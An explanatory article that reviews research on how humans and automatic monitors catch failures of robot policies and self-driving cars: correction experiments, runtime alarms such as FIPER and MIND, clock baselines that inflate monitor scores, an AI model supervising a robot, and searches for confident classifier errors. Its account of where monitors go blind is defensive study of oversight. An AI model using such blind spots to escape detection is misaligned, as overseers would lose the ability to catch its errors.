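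These objections don't seem strong enough to overturn the main result, that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes on city streets than the human drivers around them. But those drivers include drunk and distracted people. Teoh and colleagues distinguish between how humans actually drive and how well a human could drive, and consider both fair comparisons. Waymo can be much safer than the average driver even if a careful driver would have avoided hitting the girl in Santa Monica.

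### Why a low average can hide a blind spot

An average crash rate adds up the rates in different situations, each weighted by its share of the miles:

$$\text{average rate} = \sum_i p_i\, r_i$$

A situation with a tiny share p hardly affects the total, even if its rate r is terrible. Suppose that one mile in a thousand runs past a school at drop-off time, and that a fleet of robotaxis is five times as dangerous there as people are but much safer everywhere else. With invented numbers:

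| Injury crashes per million miles | Humans | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Past schools at drop-off | 10 | 50 |
| Everywhere else | 4 | 0.7 |
| **Average, 0.1% of miles past schools** | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| **Average, 5% of miles past schools** | 4.3 | 3.2 |

On the first mix of roads, the fleet has 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so it is safer on average, but it is more dangerous than they are outside the school. If the company then won a contract to drive children to school and the share of its driving near schools rose to 5%, its advantage would shrink to 26%, even though the software hadn't changed.

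The average also leaves out errors that haven't hurt anyone yet, such as a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus without hitting a child. NHTSA's query into school bus violations, which Claims Journal reported in November, is therefore consistent with the 82% that Waymo published about six weeks earlier. Waymo also combines the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would make the results less certain. A fault that lasts nine weeks, as the one behind the 2025 recall did, can easily go unnoticed in a total that covers years.

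A single striking failure doesn't prove that the average is wrong. Seven pedestrian injuries where the benchmark predicts 93 is good evidence that Waymo's cars don't have a general problem with pedestrians. It doesn't show whether they have a problem with children hidden by a queue at 8:30 in the morning, because nobody has published a separate count of those cases. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had passed through a school zone, and how many pickups and drop-offs each had made in one. Those answers are blank in the public copy too.

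## How well people foresee a robot's failures

A careful driver can anticipate a child stepping out from behind an SUV before the child is visible. People who supervise robots need similar foresight because they have to stop a bad movement before the robot completes it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they foresee some kinds of failure much better than others.

### Sixty people and a robot that sorts shapes

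In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise a robot arm through 64 attempts to place a coloured shape in the hole of the same colour. If the arm seemed to be going wrong, the person could push it by hand towards the right hole.

The researchers programmed a competent robot that headed for the correct hole in 75% of attempts and an incompetent one that did so in 25%. Half of the planned failures ended in a hole of the wrong colour, and the other half missed the holes. The arm also moved in one of three ways. A predictable path was short and direct, a legible path exaggerated its direction so that an observer could guess the goal early, and an illegible path first headed towards the wrong goals. Ten people took part in each of the six resulting versions of the experiment.

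The robot followed a script and everyone got the maximum payment, but participants believed that it was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. The researchers recorded when participants first corrected each movement, whether it needed correcting, how hard they pushed and how precisely they placed the shape.

Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot, and therefore to correct it later and miss more of its failures. They report the opposite:

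| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Planned successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path left at first correction, predictable motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Path left at first correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |

Legible motion did not make people significantly better at telling when to step in, although groups of ten are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

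### Why people might hold back

Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. By the time the incompetent robot's failure is obvious, less than 5% of the path remains, so a person who reacts slightly slowly misses the chance to correct it.

People missed fewer corrections in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Tiredness would have had the opposite effect, so it doesn't explain the difference between the robots, even though the incompetent one needed 48 corrections and the competent one only 16. The improvement also counts against the idea that people gave up on a robot that never seemed to learn. The difficulty of the failures can't explain the difference either, because both robots failed in the same two ways.

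A standard calculation from psychology helps here. It separates how well people can tell good movements from bad ones from how readily they intervene:

$$d' = z(\text{share of failures corrected}) - z(\text{share of successes corrected})$$

The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, and d′ is 0 for someone who can't tell the two apart. The average rates give a d′ of about 3.3 for the incompetent robot and 3.2 for the competent one. People could apparently judge both robots about equally well but were less willing to interrupt the incompetent one. Giving it the benefit of the doubt would explain this better than inattention would.

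The result also fits a desire to save effort, since someone who has to push a robot's arm 48 times may wait to be sure that each push is necessary. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but a version in which people corrected the robot by pressing a button might.

Needless corrections may be a simpler explanation for the difference in timing. The averages include them, and people gave them more often to the competent robot. If they tended to come early, they would make people seem quicker to spot that robot's errors than they were.

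### Figures that conflict

The published rates are inconsistent, which affects the main result. Wang and colleagues also report that failures made up 4.1% of the uncorrected movements for the incompetent robot and 7.1% for the competent one. But if people missed 11.3% of the incompetent robot's 48 failures, each person left about 5.4 failures and 15.7 successes uncorrected, so the share should be about 26%. The same calculation for the competent robot gives about 1%.

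The number of corrections doesn't match the rates either. Calculating from the rates gives about 1,290 corrections for the incompetent robot and 610 for the competent one, but the paper counts 1,411 and 539. The fit is much better if the labels "competent" and "incompetent" are the wrong way round for two measures, the missed corrections and the share of uncorrected movements that were failures. The expected counts are then about 1,410 and 570, and the expected shares are close to the published ones.

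It is only a guess that the labels were swapped, but if they were, the surprising result would reverse. People would have missed 11.3% of the competent robot's failures and 2.8% of the incompetent one's. The d′ values would be 2.5 for the competent robot and 4.0 for the incompetent one, so people would have been worse at judging the competent robot, as we would expect from complacency in drivers. Someone needs to check the raw data before robot designers rely on either version. The finding that people needlessly corrected the competent robot more often doesn't depend on whether the labels were swapped.

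### How a missed correction becomes a false "safe" label

Many methods that learn from corrections treat a supervisor's silence as approval. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 movements, 400 of them wrong, and its supervisor misses 10% of the wrong ones but never corrects a good one. The robot's training data then contain 640 movements labelled safe, of which 40, or about 6%, are wrong.

The harm depends on how those 40 missed errors are spread across situations. Suppose the wrong movements come from ten kinds of situation, with 40 in each. If the supervisor misses errors at random, each kind gets about 36 corrections and four false "safe" labels, and software that counts labels, like the Catcher agent's, can easily identify all ten. If the supervisor instead always overlooks one kind and catches the other nine, that kind gets 40 "safe" labels and no corrections. The miss rate is 10% in both cases,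 but in the second the robot and the supervisor share a blind spot, and more supervision by the same person would only add false labels.

Wang and colleagues advise developers to be more wary of people's silence when the robot is competent. They report that 7.1% of the competent robot's uncorrected movements were failures, compared with 4.1% of the incompetent robot's. But the design of the experiment implies the opposite. With the published miss rates, the shares would be about 1% for the competent robot and 26% for the incompetent one. If the labels on the miss rates were swapped, the shares would be about 4% and 8%. In both cases, silence is less reliable for the incompetent robot because it makes so many more wrong movements for people to miss.

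Late corrections also create false labels. If a person steps in with 5% of the path left, software that treats everything before the correction as approved will learn most of a wrong path as correct. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, the expert gives the software some information about how late the corrections come. The software uses this to work out which earlier states the robot should have avoided. In simulation, this method worked better than methods that ignore the delay.

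Teegavarapu and colleagues scored the interventions of their eight supervisors and found that the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

Some learning methods give uncorrected movements less weight than corrections. *MILE* (2025) also models how a person decides whether to intervene. Such a model could account for a supervisor who is reluctant to interrupt. It would probably be much less useful when the supervisor doesn't recognise the error, because that person's failure to intervene looks the same as satisfaction.

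### Robots that trained without people

Some failures are easy to foresee even though the training data doesn't cover them. Most large collections of robot demonstrations show a robot working alone. Anyone who has shared a kitchen would probably expect a robot trained on them to bump into people's hands.

For *HABIT* (2026), Song, Jeong and colleagues recorded 10,563 demonstrations in which one person worked at a table with two robot arms while another controlled the arms remotely. The recordings total 164 hours and cover 60 tasks. They then trained two general-purpose robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on about 200 demonstrations of each of six tasks and tested them 20 times per task. For four tasks, they also trained the models on a similar number of demonstrations with nobody at the table.

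The typical failure depended on the kind of task. When the person and the robot worked in parallel, the robot collided with the person. When the person pointed at a target, the robot sometimes chose a different one. In joint tasks, the robot started its next step before the person had finished. The joint tasks couldn't be compared with robot-only training, because the robot can't demonstrate them alone.

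Training with people present reduced collisions sharply in the parallel tasks, which also had the largest gains in success. It helped less with pointing. In one pointing task it made almost no difference, because the spoken-style instruction already told the robot which donut to pick up. These are the results after training with people:

| Task | π0.5 success | Conflicts in which π0.5 hit the person | Conflicts in which GR00T hit the person |
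|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting waste in parallel | 65% | 0 of 43 | 5 of 47 |
| Packing boxes in parallel | 85% | 0 of 49 | 3 of 63 |
| Putting bread in the indicated container | 70% | – | – |
| Serving the indicated donut | 95% | – | – |
| Cleaning a shelf together | 45% | – | – |
| Laying napkins together | 95% | – | – |

A conflict here means the person's arm entered the robot's workspace while the robot was acting. π0.5 backed away every time, so its remaining failures in the parallel tasks were apparently handling errors, such as failed grasps.

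Song and colleagues set out to teach robots to work around people, but they had to see the robot fail before they knew what their demonstrations lacked. In early recordings of the waste-sorting task, the operators paused the arms when the person came close, and the trained robot often hit the person. After the team told the operators to pull the arms back instead, the robot learned to retreat. The robot also started before the person pointed, because in the recordings the gesture always came right after the instruction. The team then varied the delay up to 30 seconds, and the new robot would wait as long as four minutes.

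The new training also had gaps. A robot that had learned to wait for a gesture kept waiting when nobody was there to give one, until the team added demonstrations without people. With two people at the table, π0.5 avoided 44 of 46 collisions. The other two happened when both people moved at the same time, which was missing from the training data because each recording included only one person.

*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates in simulation how much a robot loses by ignoring people. It compares two expert controllers programmed with the same movement skills on 37 tasks. The one that received information about what the person was doing succeeded in 99% of attempts, and the other in 48%. Four learned policies succeeded in only 6% to 19%, although their training included people. Most of their failures came from handling objects and recovering from errors, so better awareness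 of people would solve only part of the problem. In a real-world test on one family of tasks, training on the simulated data helped when a person did part of the job but not when the person interrupted it.

### Predicting success and failure

In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge learned robot policies before watching them. The analysis included 101 participants, none of them robotics experts. Each considered 16 household tasks, such as moving a pot from a sink to a stove. Before the robot started, they saw a picture of it and, in some cases, its estimated success rate, which was the actual rate from published tests. They then watched the robot succeed or fail, with the outcome chosen at random according to that rate.

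People who saw the estimate predicted the outcome correctly 61.9% of the time. Always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate, since the robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average. This comparison is a little unfair to the participants because they rated their confidence instead of making a yes-or-no prediction, and the researchers counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. But even when participants were most confident of success, the average success rate they had seen was only about 76%.

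Software can do somewhat better than guessing once the robot starts moving. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) describes a program that predicts failure from a robot model's internal activity. Using only the part of each run in which the robot could still recover, the program scored 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing. The program could follow the attempt, while Sheidlower's participants had to judge from a still picture and text, so the score doesn't show that it beats people. Neither study compared predictions by people and software given the same information.

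How a robot fails also affects what people expect of it next. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss. The researchers combined each bet with the person's confidence into a score from −5 (sure of the coin) to 5 (sure of the robot), and measured how it changed after a failure:

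| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
| Froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 |

The evidence for differences among the five failures is fairly weak after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and a person was secretly controlling the robot in all the videos. Still, 42% of the people who saw the robot throw away the thermos and leave the bottle on the table thought it had succeeded, even though any of them who had bet on the robot had just lost $2.

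People otherwise judged what had happened well, and 94% of all participants agreed with the researchers about whether the robot had succeeded. By comparison, *FailBench* (2026) tested thirteen models that process images and text, and the best scored 77% at judging recorded robot attempts, though those recordings were much more varied.

If the robot puts a thermos in the bin, a supervisor could easily approve the error by staying silent, because the arm moves smoothly, picks up something that resembles a bottle and puts it where a bottle should go. Clumsy failures are much easier to notice, which fits the finding that the supervisors in Teegavarapu's study tended to step in when the robot stalled.

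Trust also returned quickly. After two videos of the robot binning the bottle correctly, 95% of participants bet on it with at least moderate confidence. That confidence is reasonable if the first failure was an accident. But if the robot's software can't distinguish a thermos from a disposable bottle, two successes give little reason to trust it with the next thermos when there is no sign that the fault has been fixed.

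## Automatic failure alarms for robot arms

People notice when a robot arm stalls, but they can easily miss a smooth movement towards the wrong object. Several research teams have built software that monitors a learned policy while it runs and raises an alarm when a failure seems likely. These monitors can use information that people can't get from watching the arm, such as how much the policy's possible next movements differ, but they have blind spots too.

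### Two warning signs inside the policy

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduced FIPER, a monitor that needs no examples of failure. Failures are risky to collect on real hardware, and there are too many kinds to record them all.

FIPER works with policies that copy demonstrations and generate their movements partly at random. Given the same camera image twice, such a policy may plan to pass an obstacle on the left the first time and on the right the second. It plans 8 or 16 actions, carries out the first few, and plans again.

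FIPER's first score measures how unfamiliar the current observation is. It uses two neural networks. One, g, has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary. The other, f, trains to reproduce those outputs on observations from successful runs. It learns to match them for observations like those it trained on, and usually does worse on others. The score for an observation o is the distance between the two outputs:

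$$s(o) = \lVert f(o) - g(o) \rVert$$

Both networks receive the features that the policy extracts from the camera images, not the images themselves. This makes the score less sensitive to visual details that don't matter to the policy.

The second score measures how scattered the policy's plans are. At each planning step, FIPER has the policy generate between 30 and 256 alternative plans and calculates where each would put the gripper. It divides the space into cells and computes the entropy, where p is the share of plans that end up in cell c:

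$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

If half of 32 plans go to the left of a cup and half to the right, with each group in a single cell, the entropy is 1 bit. If the plans are spread evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits. The average distance between plans could be the same in both cases, even though the first policy has two clear options and the second has no clear plan. FIPER adds up the entropy over all future steps in the plan.

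Both scores can rise briefly during a successful run, so FIPER sums each over a window of recent steps. It raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds at once, because either can be high without a failure. The policy may be able to handle an unfamiliar scene, and its plans may scatter in a familiar one because the human demonstrators did the task in different ways.

### A threshold from ten successful runs

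A method called conformal prediction sets the thresholds so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. In its simplest form, the developer records the highest score in each of M successful runs, sorts these values, and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold. If δ is the acceptable rate of false alarms, then

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose that ten successful runs had these highest scores:

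2.1, 2.4, 2.5, 2.8, 3.0, 3.1, 3.3, 3.6, 4.0, 5.2

For a false-alarm rate of at most 20%, k is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9, so the threshold is 4.0. An eleventh successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking. Its score exceeds 4.0 only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2/11, or 18%. For a limit of 10%, the threshold is 5.2 and the probability is 1/11, or 9%. For a limit of 5%, k is 11, but there are only ten scores, so the threshold has to be infinite and the alarm would never sound. Römer and colleagues also had ten runs for each of their two real-robot tasks.

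The guarantee covers only false alarms. It limits the chance that a new successful run sets off the alarm at any point, under the same conditions as the calibration runs. It doesn't limit missed failures, because the calculation uses no failed runs, and an alarm that never sounds would satisfy it. It also doesn't cover successful runs with new objects or different lighting. Even under the same conditions, it holds only on average over the calibration sets a developer might collect. With the 10% limit, there is about an 11% chance that all ten calibration runs have such low scores that the true false-alarm rate is above 20%.

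Requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds preserves the guarantee, since the combined alarm can't sound more often than either would alone. Strictly, the runs that set the thresholds should differ from those that trained the first score, but the researchers used the same runs for both. Their best results also come from a more sensitive threshold that changes during the run, which the guarantee does not cover.

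### What FIPER caught

The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. To provoke failures, they changed conditions such as block sizes, the starting position of a chair and the twist of a rope.

| Task | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 75% | 43% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 84% | 38% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 98% | 56% |
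| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 100% | 30% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | 100% | 7% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **35%** |

On average, the alarm came 30% of the way through the maximum length of a run, which leaves time to intervene. The most accurate earlier method caught 55% of failures and raised false alarms on 16% of successful runs. FIPER is better if missing a failure is much worse than stopping unnecessarily.

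The false alarms would still be a serious problem for a reliable robot. If a robot fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, FIPER's average rates imply 92 correct alarms and 315 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be real. With the constant threshold described above, the false-alarm rate fell to 13%, but FIPER caught only 59% of failures. Even 13% is above the limits of 1% to 10% that the researchers had set, and they attribute the excess to the changed conditions in their tests.

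FIPER can detect disagreement among the policy's plans, a warning sign that a person watching the arm can't see because the arm carries out only one of them. But FIPER could easily miss an error that the policy makes with confidence. If a policy's features barely distinguish a reusable thermos from a disposable bottle, the scene looks familiar and the plans may all agree, so both scores stay low while the robot puts the thermos in the bin.

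A stalled robot can be hard to detect for a similar reason. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) distinguishes erratic failures from those where the robot behaves consistently but makes no progress. A robot that keeps producing the same output may stand still without any inconsistency between its successive plans. Agia therefore combines a consistency check with a model that uses video to check whether the task is advancing. FIPER's second score probably has the same weakness, since identical plans have zero entropy. A person would easily notice this failure, as supervisors did in the experiments on robot corrections.

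### Reading a policy's internal features

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) describe MIND, a monitor meant to detect and explain failures in policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

Such a policy represents each situation as long lists of numbers, and each number mixes several meanings. MIND uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite these lists as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time (about 50 of 16,384 in one simulated test). The researchers gave a feature a name such as "gripper near the bowl" only if the name was accurate at least 90% of the times the feature was active, including in runs they hadn't used to choose the name.

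These feature names can distinguish failures that look the same from outside. If a gripper closes just short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. If the "about to close" feature is active but the "near the bowl" feature is not, the policy apparently closed the gripper too early.

To detect failures, MIND records which named features are active, how long they stay active, and how often they switch on and off. Unlike FIPER, it learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. It combines the records into a failure score and sounds an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row.

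The researchers tested it with the robot model π0.5, first in simulation and then on a physical arm. In the stove task, the arm puts a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. In the cups task, it stacks two cups inside a third.

| π0.5 | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Four simulated tasks | 99% of 77 | 3% of 88 |
| Stove, physical robot | 8 of 11 | 1 of 8 |
| Cups, physical robot | 8 of 14 | 1 of 8 |

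The physical results probably overstate the monitor's performance somewhat, because they come from the best of several versions, and a different version was best for each task. On the cups task, the best version scored 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. The 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.90, so that result is also statistically compatible with guessing.

The explanations were less reliable than the alarms. A language model turned the feature record into a short note, which named the right failure in only 3 of the 8 stove cases that the researchers could check. It often confused failing to grasp the lid with failing to place it. The features for holding the lid sometimes became active when the hand was empty, though a person with a clear view would see at once that it was.

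### Why the alarm missed the first cup

On the cups task, MIND sounded the alarm in all six attempts where the second cup went wrong, but in none of the four where the first cup did. It also caught two of the other four failures. If the six alarms had fallen at random among the ten first-cup and second-cup failures, the chance of this exact split would have been 1 in 210. The researchers may have noticed the pattern only afterwards, in which case this figure somewhat overstates the evidence. But they also have an explanation, which is that the first-cup attempts ended before reaching any state in which MIND had learned to recognise failure.

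In the failed physical runs, a human operator stopped the arm about two seconds after something went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames showed the failure. In simulated runs with another model, OpenVLA, failed attempts continued to the time limit, and about 65% of the frames showed the failure.

The small number of physical attempts doesn't seem to be the main problem. When Ahmed and colleagues cut the OpenVLA data down to the same number of runs, the monitor's median score was still between 0.86 and 1.00. Adding more physical attempts of the same kind didn't improve the monitor.

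This is a blind spot in the alarm, separate from whatever made the policy drop or miss the cup. The alarm repeats the error in the same kind of situation, and its low score looks just like that of a run that is going well. A developer who relied on it would have no reason to look more closely at the first cup.

The same thing happened in Catcher, where the oracle's corrections kept the agent away from the worst states, so those states got no labels. A careful operator protects the robot but also prevents the failure recordings that the alarm needs. Operators could get them by letting some failures continue, at least when the robot can only drop a plastic cup, though this would be a bad idea if it were handling a pan of hot oil.

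The operator recognised the first-cup failures that the alarm missed. In the stove-task failures that the alarm caught, it went off a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. The alarm may have detected the problem sooner, or the operator may have seen it and waited to be sure.

### Telling a failure from a long run

An alarm can also score well without responding to the failure. In many tests, a run stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. A timer that sounds after most successful runs have ended will then catch nearly every failure.

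Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, measured how much this matters. They replaced the monitor's score with a clock that counts steps and has no access to the robot's cameras, position or plans, then calibrated it in the same way as the real monitor. They also worked out the best balanced accuracy that any such clock could reach. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. If F_S(t) and F_F(t) are the shares of successful and failed runs that have ended by step t, the limit is

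$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \max_t\,[F_S(t) - F_F(t)]\Big)$$

If 96% of successful runs have ended by step 30 and all failed runs are still going, a timer set to go off just after step 30 detects failures with a balanced accuracy of 98%. The highest balanced accuracy possible with a timer alone was at least 76% in 21 of the 25 sets of published robot runs examined.

They then compared the calibrated clock with FIPER on FIPER's own five tasks. The last column of the table includes only runs that were still going after a quarter of the maximum time, and counts only alarms before that point. All these runs have lasted equally long by then, so a clock would score exactly 50%.

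| Balanced accuracy | FIPER | Clock | FIPER, first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 66% | 73% | 55% |
| Stacking blocks | 73% | 50% | 60% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 71% | 97% | 53% |
| Folding a pretzel | 85% | 85% | 67% |
| Pushing a chair | 97% | 100% | Too few runs |

The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks, but it sounds late, when the robot may already have dropped something. On a measure that rewards earlier warnings, the clock scored lower than FIPER on every task, though the difference was clear only for stacking and the pretzel. FIPER's early alarms beat chance on sorting and stacking, but they are much weaker than the overall accuracy suggests. For the T-shaped block, Li and colleagues found no reliable sign that they were better than chance.

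A further experiment confirmed the cause. The researchers ran another robot policy 816 times in simulation and changed only the rule for ending a run. The clock's balanced accuracy was 50% when all runs lasted equally long and 96.5% when runs ended at success.

They also tested how much camera images help a monitor that already has the elapsed time and the robot's movements. In 1,248 simulated runs of two tasks, the images raised its score by only 0.0035 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers had decided beforehand that a gain below 0.02 would be too small to matter in practice. The result suggests that a monitor with cameras may not be getting much from them. It doesn't mean that vision is useless, because the robot's movements already reflect what the policy saw.

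This objection applies less to MIND. Ahmed and colleagues compared it with a rule that sounds an alarm once a run has lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. That rule responded 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, while MIND took 10 to 28. But a failed run that continues to the time limit gives any alarm more chances to sound. On the physical robot, the operator stopped failed attempts early, which reduced this advantage and may explain part of the gap between the simulated and physical results.

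A timer is still useful because it takes almost no effort to add and detects a stalled robot when nobody is in the room. Someone watching the arm would probably notice the stall sooner.

### A general AI model as the supervisor

None of these alarms fixes the problem it detects. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present RoboHarness-Zero, which has a general AI model supervise the robot and step in. The main test covered 200 scenes in a simulated kitchen. The supervisor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the robot policy was Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which the researchers did not retrain.

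The policy controls the robot by default. After about every eight seconds of movement, the supervisor examines images from three cameras and checks for progress on the current step. If the robot is stuck or has chosen the wrong object, the supervisor first rewrites the instruction. After two failed physical attempts, or sooner if something goes badly wrong, the supervisor can move the arm itself for a limited time before handing control back.

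In one scene, the robot's task was to put a suitable tool for peeling a cucumber on a cutting board. The robot left the peeler in the drawer, so the supervisor told it, "Place the green-handled peeler on the cutting board." The robot delivered a knife instead. The supervisor then moved the gripper to the peeler, and the policy completed the task.

Alone, the policy succeeded in 115 scenes (57.5%). Under supervision, it succeeded in 141 (70.5%). The supervised robot completed 37 of the 85 scenes that the policy had failed alone, and failed 11 that it had completed. The rescue rate depended on what had gone wrong:

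| Failure when the policy worked alone | Rescued | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object or location | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Wrong order, or lost track of progress | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| Physical error on a task it sometimes completes | 22 of 40 | 55% |
| Physical error on a task it had never completed | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Unclear | 2 of 6 | 33% |

The low rate for wrong objects is surprising, because the supervisor is supposed to be good at choosing the right object. The peeler scene suggests this may be because the policy can still reach for the wrong tool after a clearer instruction, even when the supervisor has identified the right one. With only 20 such failures, the true rate could also be quite different.

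Of the 48 scenes that the robot failed both alone and under supervision, the supervisor intervened in 46, but the help didn't work. In 25 of these scenes, the last obstacle was physical, such as a failed grasp, which a better alarm would do little to fix.

### Eleven tasks lost under supervision

The supervisor intervened in all 11 scenes that the policy completed alone but failed under supervision. It took over the arm in nine and only rewrote the instruction in the other two. In three scenes, its corrective grasp missed and its control software then kept the gripper closed, which made a second attempt impossible. In another case, it told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn, a mistake that a person watching would be unlikely to make.

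A control test casts doubt on whether supervision caused the 11 failures on tasks that the robot had completed alone. Shen and colleagues ran the 200 scenes again without the AI supervisor, using software that just repeated the original instruction every eight seconds. The robot succeeded in 113 scenes, almost the same total as before. It failed 19 that it had completed alone, including all 11 that it lost under supervision, and completed 17 that it had failed. The robot could therefore do these 11 tasks, but not reliably, and the supervisor may have stepped in because they were already going wrong. The faulty gripper control probably did take away some of the robot's chances to recover.

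The control test also reduces the number of rescues that can be attributed to the AI supervisor, since repeating the instruction was enough to complete 15 of the 37. The fairest comparison uses scenes where both runs without the supervisor had the same result. The supervised robot completed 22 of the 68 scenes that both runs failed and all 96 that both completed. So the supervisor helps, and it seems to do little harm on tasks that the policy performs reliably.

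Whether supervision is worthwhile also depends on how good the policy is. If a policy succeeds alone in a share b of tasks and the supervisor rescues a share s of its failures, supervision breaks even when the robot keeps at least this share of its successes:

$$r = 1 - \frac{1-b}{b}\,s$$

With a rescue rate of 43.5%, Xiaomi's policy had to keep only about 68% of its successes to break even, and it kept 90%. At the same rescue rate, a policy that already succeeds 95% of the time would have to keep about 98%. As robot policies improve, a supervisor that intervenes too readily could easily make them worse.

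An AI supervisor can check every step against the full instruction for hours, which people do badly because they get bored. It should be most useful for catching errors that look competent, such as a robot stirring a pot while the second piece of broccoli is still on the counter. In the experiment with the plastic bottle, many people accepted a robot's smooth handling of the wrong object as a success. But the researchers didn't have people supervise the same 200 scenes, so the results can't show whether an AI or a human supervisor is better.

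A person is clearly faster than the AI supervisor, which made an average of 71 requests per scene and spent 87% of the running time waiting for answers. The simulated kitchen pauses during the wait, but in a real kitchen, a glass knocked over by the robot would hit the floor before the answer arrived.

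## How developers search for unknown failures before release

Monitoring alarms on a working robot give a warning only once something is going wrong, and they may never go off if the system makes an error with high confidence. Developers therefore also look for failures before release. They can easily write tests for hazards they have thought of, such as a child running into the road. To find other hazards, they need a search method that doesn't depend on their imagination.

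### Spending a limited budget on labels

Researchers first developed such searches for classifiers, programs that sort images or text into categories. Suppose a developer has a trained classifier and thousands of new, unlabelled images. Checking every answer by hand is too much work. Checking only the answers with the lowest confidence is less work, but it misses errors the classifier made with high confidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues designed a search for those errors that needs the classifier's answers and confidence scores, but not its training data or inner workings.

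The search covers images that the classifier placed with high confidence in one category where mistakes have serious consequences. Systematic errors tend to cluster, so software first groups these images by similarity in features and confidence scores.

Next, the software has to decide which group to check. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, a name that comes from slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds has to choose between playing the one that has paid best so far and trying the others. Here, each group is a machine. A play means drawing a random image from the group and asking a person for the right label, and it pays out if the classifier was wrong. After one check in each group, the algorithm always picks the group with the highest score, which in simplified form is

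$$u_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n_i}}$$

where u_i is the share of checks in group i that found an error, n_i is the number of checks in that group, and T is the total number of checks. The second term favours groups that people have hardly checked.

Suppose 20 checks in one group have found ten errors, and four checks in another have found one. The scores are 1.06 and 1.51, so the next image comes from the second group despite its lower error rate. If four more checks there find nothing, the scores become 1.08 and 1.04, and the search returns to the first group. The full version also subtracts the cost of the person's time. It gives less weight to old results because every error found leaves one fewer in the group.

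For one test, the researchers split 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs in half and trained a classifier on only the black dogs and non-black cats from one half. The algorithm then searched the other half for dogs that the classifier had labelled as cats with more than 65% confidence, and could check up to a fifth of the candidates. It checked few white cats, which the classifier had been trained on, and many brown dogs and white chihuahuas. It checked all the chihuahuas before moving on to other pictures.

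The algorithm worked better than checking at random or starting with the least confident answers. It also beat two outlier detection methods that picked the images least like the training data, even though those methods had access to that data and the algorithm did not.

The search can only find errors among the images it has. If the unlabelled half had contained no white or brown dogs, checking every image in it would not have revealed the problem. The search also needs features that distinguish the errors, as do the methods for mapping an agent's blind spots.

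A bandit algorithm is also designed to find as many errors as possible within its budget, so it barely checks groups that seem unlikely to contain many. This suits a developer who wants examples for retraining, but one who has to decide where a robot can safely work needs more even coverage, such as An and colleagues used to map robot-arm failures.

### Paying people to find confident errors

People can supply examples that are missing from the developer's data. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a game in which online workers earned money by finding web pages that a classifier got wrong. One classifier was built to detect hate speech so that advertisers could keep their ads away from it.

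Random checks are a very slow way to find the worst errors of such a classifier. Suppose one page in a thousand contains hate speech, and the classifier correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. People would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it passed as harmless. They would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that it had flagged.

Workers in the game received one cent for every five pages and a bonus of up to 50 cents for an error. The bonus was larger when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer. The hate speech classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages that workers submitted, compared with 9% of the pages in the usual check, a random sample spread over all levels of confidence. A second classifier, which looked for adult content, was wrong on 25% of the submitted pages and 16% of the sampled pages.

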